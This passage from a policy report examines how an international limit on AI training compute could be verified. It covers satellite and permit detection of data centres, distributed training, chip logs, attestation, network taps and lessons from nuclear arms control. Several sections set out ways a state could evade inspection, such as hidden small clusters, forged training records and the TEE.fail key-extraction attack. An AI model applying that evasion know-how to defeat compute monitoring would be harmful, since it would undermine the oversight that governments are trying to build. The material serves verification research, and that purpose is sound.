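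Construction permits add details that satellite images can't show. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Some applications include blueprints.

Cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of computing, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated from their size that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute carry away 4.396 kW:

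144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 ≈ 212,000 kW, or 212 MW

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW for the computing equipment and about 199,000 H100-equivalents.

Few estimates can be checked this closely. Epoch thinks about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

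On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 per cent range from 30 to 79 per cent. This figure doesn't measure the chance of finding a hidden site, because Epoch learns of most sites from company announcements, news stories, social media and existing databases, and then uses images to confirm and measure them. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are often online. A government building in secret would not release this kind of information.

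Satellite images are more useful for checking claims by companies and governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee with public statements about them, and found inconsistencies at both. It deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, so the 45 MW cluster would be slightly too small.

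Searching satellite images without a tip is expensive for anyone who has to buy them. Commercial prices start at about $15 per square kilometre, so photographing all of China once would cost at least $140 million. Governments have their own satellites, but their analysts would still have to examine the images and repeat the search as new buildings went up.

### How small a site can be

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, examines how computing sites become harder to detect as they get smaller. Its main physical clue is cooling.

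| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | What else looks like it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | A large share of commercial buildings |

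A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small would stand out. The smallest site in the table fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

The closest thing to a measured detection rate comes from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. In its test set, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are very little evidence of how well it detects small data centres. Nobody had tried to hide the large ones, so the test did not measure how well it finds concealed sites.

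Some large sites are also harder to spot than the table suggests. Epoch reports that Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips but have no obvious external cooling fans. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips give off more heat in less space.

Inspectors searching power records for a hidden cluster would soon find many other sites that look like one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night, and the United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, and a government hiding a cluster could give them false ones.

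Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody conceals them. With active concealment, they think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A cluster of 32,000 is well within this range. They give no percentage for the chance of finding one because much depends on intelligence agencies' secret capabilities.

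Koopmanschap and Barten also use ownership records to set a rough upper limit on undeclared computing. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies, and they think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. That limit is too high to help much, because a million H100-equivalents could support about 31 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

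### What weakens the signal

A government could put a forbidden cluster inside an ordinary data centre, so satellites would show only a site that was already known. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the data-centre industry, argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips inside a data centre are difficult to work out from above. Inspectors might therefore have to enter the building to learn what was there.

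As chips become more efficient, an undeclared cluster also draws less power, which makes it harder to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the power drawn by a cluster equal to 32,000 H100s would fall from 45 MW to 10 MW in a little over three years. Epoch also projects a gain at the Omaha site, from about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment now to about 2,300 by the third quarter of 2028. A 10 MW site with the mix of chips projected for 2028 would hold the equivalent of 23,000 H100s.

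Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents will rise even with equally good satellites, because the images show a site's cooling and power, and each megawatt supports more computing every year. The problem would get worse if a given level of AI capability came to require less compute.

Developers can also spread training over several sites. In low-communication methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average their changes and continue. If they exchange data every hundred steps instead of every step, they send roughly a hundredth as much.

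In late 2024 Prime Intellect, an American company, trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. The machines were spread across three continents, and their chips did about 83 per cent of the work they would have done without long-distance communication delays. In 2025 the company trained INTELLECT-2 by taking an existing model with 32 billion weights and training it further by trial and error. Trial-and-error training suits scattered machines because they spend most of their time producing attempts and only occasionally need new weights.

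Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was the largest decentralised training run over the internet up to that time. It has 72 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens using machines that could join or leave during the run:

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶, but nearly half of the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Communication delays slowed the run less than they had slowed INTELLECT-1. But besides the time chips spend waiting, copies that train separately for longer may learn less from the same number of operations. Nobody has publicly measured how much less they would learn at 10²⁶ FLOP over the ordinary internet. Large companies have an easier option, since they can link their own data centres with dedicated fibre, as Google did for its first Gemini models.

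The draft treaty's ban on linking small, unregistered clusters would have been hard to enforce. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks, which led MIRI to limit each unregistered cluster to the memory of 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and multiplies the number of locations it needs by five, to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each location, and MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret.

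The estimate extrapolates from much smaller experiments and assumes that governments have already found most existing chips. A state might also need fewer locations. Scher and Thiergart's example of distributed training uses clusters of about 5,000 chips. Seven such clusters would be enough for 32,000 H100s, and each would draw about 7 MW, making it too small for Clymer's classifier to find reliably.

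Spreading hidden computing across more sites creates more chances of discovery. If searchers had a 20 per cent chance of finding each of seven sites, and the chances were independent, they would have a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁷) of finding at least one. With a 5 per cent chance for each site, that would fall to 30 per cent. Finding one site might also lead inspectors to the others through network records, shared staff or shared suppliers.

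Partly for these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. A register of chips covers many small sites as well as one large one. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten still consider this search the part of verification most likely to fail as the compute threshold falls.

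### Informants and intelligence agencies

People, rather than instruments, exposed many of the best-known secret nuclear sites. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2009 American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building another plant, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, inside a mountain at Fordow. Israeli intelligence identified a reactor in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007. In 2003 American and British intelligence tracked a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme soon afterwards.

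Intelligence can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion, the American and British governments said that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes. IAEA inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and later searches confirmed that there wasn't one. A tip about a secret data centre would therefore be much more useful if inspectors had the right to check it on site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks on AI. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper treats satellite images and public information as less robust supplements. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology and could start soon, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

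The chance that someone reports a hidden cluster depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 500 people knew and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be above 99 per cent. With 50 people it would be about 39 per cent. These figures are probably too high for a police state, which would choose loyal staff and threaten their families. Many workers might also not know that the project was forbidden, because electricians and technicians do much the same job in a legal data centre. People at an enrichment plant, by contrast, usually have a fair idea of what it makes.

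An agreement could make informants more likely to come forward by offering them rewards and safe residence abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten also list proposals to monitor where AI researchers work, since a group of experts who suddenly stop publishing or leave their employers may have joined a secret project. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed a similar clue during the Second World War, when American scientists went silent about fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it in 1942. Such clues would be weaker for AI if companies published little anyway, or if AI systems did so much of the engineering that a secret project needed few people.

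### Testing how small a hidden cluster can be found

Most of the evidence on detection comes from data centres that nobody was hiding. A fairer test would take place in a country whose government and electricity companies were willing to help. They would draw up a confidential list of little-publicised AI sites of about 1, 3, 10 and 45 MW. Searchers would get satellite images and trade records, but not the list, and would try to find the sites among ordinary data centres, factories and cryptocurrency mines.

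If searchers found all 29 randomly chosen sites of one size, the organisers could be about 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate for such sites was at least 90 per cent. With a lower rate, searchers would find all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The organisers would also have to count false alarms. If searchers wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 1,325 large data centres, inspectors would have 66 extra sites to visit.

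The organisers would then repeat the test with a few sites that their owners were trying to conceal. If searchers could reliably detect sites of 10 MW, they would very likely find a cluster of 32,000 H100s in one place, though the margin would shrink as chips improved. If they missed concealed sites of 45 MW, governments would have to depend mainly on chip registers and informants.

Distributed training needs a separate experiment. A laboratory could train the same model once in a single data centre and again across seven with slow connections between them, then compare how much computing each run needed to reach the same performance. Repeating this at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP would show whether the extra computing needed for distributed training grows with scale. If it stays small, a country could train models without a large site, and inspectors would have to look for 7 MW clusters instead of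 a single 45 MW one.

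## Telling permitted computing from forbidden computing

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they still have to work out what its chips are doing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates the question of where exported chips are from the questions of who uses them and what for. A chip register covers only location. A uranium sample is strong evidence of what a nuclear plant is for. Computing has no natural equivalent, so engineers are trying to build one.

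### Why some technologies are easier to limit

Nearly every weapon shares technology with some civilian product, so that overlap alone can't explain why some arms treaties succeed and others fail. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties of a technology matter. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using the technology for military or civilian purposes. It is high when military and civilian equipment look different, come from different production lines, are kept in different places and take a long time to convert. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, and it tends to be high for cheap technologies with many uses.

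Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe derive a prediction for each combination of the two.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Predicted prospects for a treaty | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Low | Best, because checking causes few problems | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
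| Low | Low | Modest, with intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | Nuclear technology |
| High | High | Modest, with states relying on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Warships, aircraft |
| Low | High | Worst, a "dead zone" | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 |

They tested the predictions on 24 weapons technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. By their own coding, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

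The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as happened with missiles. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both military and space facilities, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in underground silos at isolated bases, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads above ground. American analysts could tell the two apart in satellite images. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on their first limits.

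Daley points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and that the factory around it may hold valuable trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system, although Daley adds that ordinary political disputes also helped cause the negotiations over one to fail.

The chemical industry doesn't fit the theory well. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology the same scores as modern biotechnology: low distinguishability, few military uses and very many civilian ones. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections, which companies accepted after pressing for rules to protect their trade secrets. Heavy commercial use therefore doesn't rule out inspection. But AI, unlike chemical technology, has many military uses as well as many commercial ones.

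### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and they expect armed forces and businesses to use AI so widely that governments will refuse to allow inspections. They suggest that governments limit what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although other states would then discover a violation only after it had caused damage.

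Daley places the computing behind frontier AI between missile silos and biotechnology in how easy it is to verify. Outsiders can find a large cluster, as they can find a silo, but permitted and forbidden work may take place in the same building.

The two placements differ mainly because Vaynman and Volpe ask whether a system is military or civilian, while inspectors under Daley's agreement would not have to judge anyone's purpose. The agreement allows training runs above the threshold as long as they are declared and monitored, and an undeclared run of that size would break the rules whether it was civilian or military. Vaynman and Volpe's theory also covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors, so their conclusion about AI is an extrapolation from other technologies.

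If engineers could make forbidden training easy to recognise, AI would move from the dead zone to the same category as warships and aircraft. It would not join nuclear technology, because it would still have too many uses. States mostly checked treaties on warships and aircraft from outside, or with tight limits on where inspectors could go, which was possible because a battleship is easy to tell from a freighter. With AI, they would need devices inside the data centre to tell forbidden training from permitted computing.

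### Enrichment level as a dividing line

Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a bomb maker wants about 90 per cent. The IAEA classifies uranium at or above 20 per cent as highly enriched.

From outside, a centrifuge hall making reactor fuel looks the same as one making bomb material, which is partly why Vaynman and Volpe score nuclear technology low on distinguishability. They quote an American official who wrote in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear facilities by their own means, but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". The same is true of data centres today, but they differ from nuclear facilities in what an inspector can learn once inside.

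At Fordow, for example, Iran had declared that it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, but in January 2023 inspectors collected particles there enriched to 83.7 per cent. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations. The inspectors could raise and pursue the measured discrepancy without knowing anyone's intentions.

The line has exceptions. American submarines and some research reactors use highly enriched uranium, but there are few of them, and governments can make special arrangements for each.

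Enrichment is a property of the uranium itself, so an inspector can measure it years later without knowing how the uranium was made. A compute threshold instead limits the total computation used to produce a model, which is a fact about the model's history. Neither the chips nor the finished model file shows whether that total was 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, and the individual multiplications are the same in a permitted run as in a forbidden one. Inspectors would therefore need a trustworthy record of the chips' work.

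### One cluster, many jobs

The chips used to train a language model can also be used to answer customers' questions, forecast the weather or search for new drugs. Militaries often use the same suppliers as civilian customers. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, for both unclassified and secret work.

Inspectors can distinguish some permitted jobs from forbidden training by their size. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast on 32 chips in about four weeks, using many thousands of times less computing than 10²⁶ FLOP. Running a model for customers is harder to distinguish from training, because a popular service can use as many chips as a frontier training run.

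Network traffic offers one clue. Take the cluster of 50,000 chips from the earlier example and suppose that each group of 1,000 holds its own copy of a one-trillion-weight model. If the cluster processes 60 million tokens in each training step, a step takes about 18 seconds. Each group then has to share its adjustments to every weight, at 2 bytes apiece:

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 18 seconds ≈ 110 gigabytes a second

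A thousand chips answering customers at the rate estimated for Kimi K3 would send out about 190,000 tokens a second, which is less than half a megabyte per second. Training therefore produces roughly 300,000 times as much traffic between groups. If the groups exchanged adjustments only every hundred steps, the ratio would still be about 3,000. Real services narrow the gap because they also move some working data between groups, and weather simulations exchange data constantly, as training does. Traffic volume is therefore a useful warning sign, but it is less conclusive than a measurement of uranium enrichment.

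Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and the software rewards success, blurs the distinction further. Most of its chips simply run the model to produce attempts. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight and learning from it takes about 6, but chips often generate text at only a tenth of the speed they reach in training. If the developer uses every token once, the share of chip time spent running the model is:

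(2 × 10) ÷ (2 × 10 + 6) ≈ 77 per cent

Those chips send out only text, as a commercial service does. But a monitor might notice that they receive new weights every hour or so, whereas a commercial service may keep the same model for weeks.

Inspectors can't resolve some cases by watching the chips. A company could serve customers as usual for months and then train a model on the best conversations. Whether the chips that produced those conversations contributed to a training run depends on what the company did afterwards. The parties would have to settle in the agreement whether the computing used to produce such conversations counts towards the threshold.

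### Shavit's scheme for checking a training run

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to give inspectors the missing history. It works as follows.

1. At intervals, software built into each chip takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and stores a hash of it, the short string that changes if the data do.
2. The developer keeps a training record with the code, the settings, the order of the data and regular copies of the weights. This record stays with the developer.
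3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs.
4. For every hash in the logs, the developer has to produce the matching weights and show which declared run they came from.
5. Inspectors pick stretches of that run and repeat them on a computer both sides trust. They start from one saved copy of the weights and check that they arrive very close to the next. An exact match is unlikely because chips round numbers slightly differently.
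6. If the record holds up, inspectors can work out from it how much compute the run used and whether it broke any rule.

The snapshots also help distinguish training from inference. Because inference doesn't change the weights, a chip that serves customers would log the same hash for weeks, while a chip in a training run would log a new one at each snapshot.

Inspectors would have to examine relatively few chips. Suppose a forbidden run used 32,000 of the 2 million H100-equivalents in China. If inspectors read the logs of 143 chips chosen at random, they would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one from the run (1 − 0.984¹⁴³). In the United States, which has 14.4 million H100-equivalents, they would have to read the logs of about 1,035 chips for the same chance of catching a run of that size. These figures assume that inspectors have a complete register of chips to choose from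 and that nobody has altered or erased the logs.

Repeating the training takes more computing. If the developer saves the weights every 100 steps, the example run is divided into about 3,300 stretches. A trusted cluster of 3,200 H100s would take nearly eight hours to repeat one stretch and about ten days to repeat 30. If all 30 matched the saved weights, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one stretch in ten was false.

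However, a cheater might need to falsify only one stretch of the record. The record could start out accurate, jump to weights from a much larger secret run, and be accurate again from there. Inspectors would therefore have to look for sudden changes as well as checking stretches at random.

In 2021 researchers published an early method for proving that a developer had trained a model, but attacks that produced convincing false records soon appeared. In 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tried stronger checks on small language models and caught every attack published up to then. Their result is encouraging, but a government hiding a frontier training run would spend far more on inventing new attacks than academics had.

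### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues make checks of this kind part of a larger system. They want inspectors to confirm that declared work happened as described, that the models involved meet the rules, and that the declarations cover all computing in known data centres. Searching for hidden sites is a separate task. They propose three layers based on equipment, in addition to the three that depend on people.

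| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total computing, and a trusted cluster repeats samples of the declared work | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
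| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that any one of the six layers could verify compliance if governments implemented it fully, and that the layers are largely independent. The equipment layers may be less independent than that, because network taps and analogue sensors both need a small cluster that the two sides trust, and a flaw in it could defeat both layers.

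The sensor layer also has the same weakness as plutonium accounting at Rokkasho, because a small percentage error in a very large plant is a large amount. In a data centre with a million H100s, a run on 32,000 of them uses only 3.2 per cent of the chips. Power meters are accurate enough to detect that much electricity use, but the amount of computing per kilowatt-hour depends on how efficiently the software uses the chips. An operator who ran the chips at 40 per cent of their maximum speed but reported 38 per cent would hide a twentieth of the computing, equal to the output of 50,000 chips.

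### Trusting the chip's own record

Unlike uranium, which carries no record of who used it or why, a chip can produce a signed record of what it has run, called an attestation. This is probably the greatest advantage AI has over nuclear material for verification. The maker builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts a job, it computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with the key. Anyone with the maker's matching public key can check the signature.

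Nvidia already sells AI chips that do this. Customers mostly use it to confirm that a cloud company hasn't tampered with a machine they rent. Under a treaty, the machine's owner would be the suspect, and would have years of physical access to the chip and perhaps a government's laboratories for tampering with it.

In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read data passing between a processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers. With keys for signing attestations, an attacker could make unprotected work on Nvidia chips appear protected. A valid signature from today's hardware would therefore not be enough evidence for a treaty, though better enclosures might stop this particular attack.

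The inspected country also has reason for distrust, because a chip that reports on its owner might reveal more than it should. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security holes in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. American inspectors would be at least as wary of attestations from Huawei.

### Recording the traffic instead

Other engineers therefore try to avoid relying on the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers how to record the data entering and leaving a cluster when neither side trusts the other's processors. One option is to divide the light in a fibre-optic cable with a passive splitter, which has no electronics to corrupt. Each country can then hash the same traffic on its own computer.

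*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how such recordings could feed into an inspection. Network taps capture the evidence, and the operator commits to a record of it before learning which parts inspectors will examine. Inspectors then choose random samples and analyse them on computers cut off from any network. Under New START, the host likewise had to declare the warheads on every missile before inspectors picked one. The designers intend the system to identify each pass of data through a model, when it ran and on which hardware, and so to distinguish inference from training.

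Random sampling can be far more precise than power meters. If 3,000 samples all matched the declared work, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.1 per cent of the work was falsely declared (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The method is easier to apply to inference, where a sample is one question and its answer, than to training, where thousands of chips work on the same step. It covers only the cables that have taps, so inspectors would have to confirm that there were no untapped cables.

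A mathematical proof could in principle replace the sealed inspection room. As an article in Lawfare explains, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the program, data and result are correct without seeing the data. The tap system's designers are holding off on using such proofs until the technique matures.

### What exists at the end of 2026

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint study by twelve Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), groups these options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary. Judging by the names, oversight covers audits and interviews, proof covers cryptographic evidence, and infrastructure covers equipment in chips or data centres. According to the study, the methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements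 both countries accept will take more research and testing.

One approach is to turn a broad aim into specific claims that someone can check. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by people who build verification tools, gives examples: that a cluster is running a particular model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. These claims are much easier to check than a promise to use AI only for peaceful purposes.

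The equipment for telling permitted computing from forbidden computing is mostly unfinished. Chips with attestation are on sale, and researchers have repeated training runs at small scale, but there seems to be no public case of inspectors verifying a frontier run against an operator who was trying to deceive them. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that cheats could probably get around all the equipment-based layers until researchers made substantial progress on the open problems. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey dated 1 December 2026 by a non-specialist who posts as David (in Somerville), still finds the technical tools unready for use. It concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that the tools, once ready, would let them reopen.

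The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. Even on pessimistic assumptions, it judges that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort, and that existing hardware is enough for some agreements. One of its schemes combines special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The two assessments are compatible because most of these tools have not yet had that effort.

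### Military and classified work

Classified computing is the hardest case. A company might let a sealed machine repeat part of a training run in return for permission to operate, but an intelligence agency would be reluctant to let a foreign device near its data and may not want to admit that a computing job exists.

Nuclear safeguards have a similar gap. The standard agreement lets a state withdraw uranium from inspection for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. No state has yet used the exemption, so nobody knows how well the IAEA could rule out diversion while the material was outside inspection. An equivalent exemption for computing would cover work that armed forces do every day.

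An agreement could leave out some AI. The Oxford report expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in weapons. A limit on training could exempt most of these devices, because a device such as a drone runs a model that has already been trained. The limit would have to cover classified data centres, since a government that wanted to break the agreement would put the forbidden training run in one.

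One possible compromise is to allow each country a limited number of uninspected chips. With 3,200 H100s, a country would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, too long for most developers to find useful. Inspectors would still have to count the chips and check that they weren't linked to others, but they wouldn't have to see what the chips were used for. The limit would need to cover all of a country's secret computing, since otherwise several agencies could combine their allowances. It would also need to fall as training methods improved. The main objection is that armed forces may already want many more than 3,200 chips for secret work, and their demand is likely to grow.

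Classified clusters above the allowance would need a device that showed only whether their operators had kept the rules, like the green and red lamps in the British-Norwegian exercise. Such a device is harder to build for computing because it would have to detect forbidden training in software its designers had never seen.

### A trial with mixed work

Governments could test all this on a cluster of about 2,000 chips, some from Nvidia and some from Huawei. The cluster would serve customers, run weather simulations, carry out declared reinforcement learning and process a sealed job standing in for classified work. American and Chinese teams would take turns as operator and inspector. In 50 of the 100 rounds, the operator would hide a training run on 60 chips, or 3 per cent of the cluster. Operators would be allowed to open the machines, alter the software and forge records, with help from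 their national laboratories.

If inspectors caught all 50 hidden runs, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate was at least 94 per cent. The 50 honest rounds would show how often the system raised a false alarm. If the system did well on both measures, inspectors would have something close to an enrichment reading for computing, and larger trials could then test whether it worked as well for a whole data centre.

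If inspectors succeeded everywhere except in the sealed job, an agreement would need an allowance for classified chips that both armed forces could accept. If operators regularly forged their records without being caught, inspectors could judge a cluster only by what it was capable of running. They would have to treat every unexamined group of 32,000 H100s as possibly carrying out a forbidden run, and the agreement would have to limit the size of ordinary commercial data centres too.

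## Secrecy, access and how much assurance is enough

Chip logs, network taps and sealed test rooms all depend on a government letting foreign inspectors or their instruments into its data centres. Governments have often refused that kind of access, sometimes when they had nothing forbidden to hide. People who think access and politics matter more than the material being controlled rely largely on this record.

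### Why inspection can sink an agreement

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why two rivals rarely agree to stop an arms race when doing so would save them both money. A state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side look everywhere, so fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why such agreements are rare. But an inspector who looks everywhere also learns other things. Someone who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may find out how to attack it.

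Any deal therefore has to satisfy a transparency requirement and a security requirement. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile. It must also reveal little enough that the monitoring side would rather keep the agreement than use the information to attack or build up its own forces.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the transparency requirement works. Suppose a month of secret work has a 2 per cent chance of producing a new weapon worth 100 to the cheat, so the expected gain is 2. If the cheat would lose 10 in benefits from the deal when caught, a 20 per cent chance of detection each month is enough to deter it. If the weapon is worth 300, the chance of detection has to be 60 per cent. If it is worth 600, the expected gain is 12, and even certain detection at the end of each month would not deter the cheat. Weekly checks still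 could, because a week's work has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of success, which reduces the expected gain to 3.

Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result is that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting the weapon. A state that notices cheating immediately is no worse off than if it had never signed, and both sides save money until the cheating starts. Detecting cheating conflicts with protecting secrets only when the access needed for detection reveals too much. Their online appendix extends the main results to cases where both rivals could arm.

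Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office had the job of concealing the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

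Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces because it didn't want France to discover how weak they were. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could see under construction.

Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so the cases can't show how often this conflict prevents agreements. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy mainly because adequate inspection is so often dangerous.

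### How nuclear inspectors separated signal from secret

In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how American monitors under the INF Treaty of 1987 spent thirteen years outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, watching every truck that left. American engineers had designed a sensor for the factory gate that could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones without revealing details of the permitted ones.

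The covers over warheads under New START served the same purpose, as did the information barrier, with its green and red lamps, in the British-Norwegian exercise. But an information barrier still records the secret internally, so the host has to be sure that the secret can't leak, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged the lamps.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), proposed a method that never records the secret. They published a fuller version in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge protocol lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a warhead matches a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

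In a hypothetical example, one small detector counts neutrons passing through a warhead and restarts from 0 whenever it would reach 8. A genuine warhead would add 4 to the count.

1. The host secretly sets two detectors to the same random number, say 5.
2. One goes behind the reference warhead and the other behind the warhead under test.
3. If both are genuine, each detector should finish at 5 + 4 = 9, which it shows as 1. The inspector sees two 1s but learns nothing about the 4, because the starting number could have been anything from 0 to 7.
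4. If someone has removed plutonium and the tested warhead adds 6 instead, its detector shows 5 + 6 = 11 as 3, and the mismatch exposes the fake.

A dishonest host could set the detector behind the fake to 3, so that 3 + 6 also ends at 1. To prevent this, the inspector randomly decides which detector goes behind which warhead, as Glaser (2015) describes in a presentation at Los Alamos. If the inspector swaps the detectors, the genuine warhead gives 7 and the fake gives 3. The inspector has a 50 per cent chance of catching the fraud in each round, and about a 97 per cent chance over five rounds (1 − 0.5⁵).

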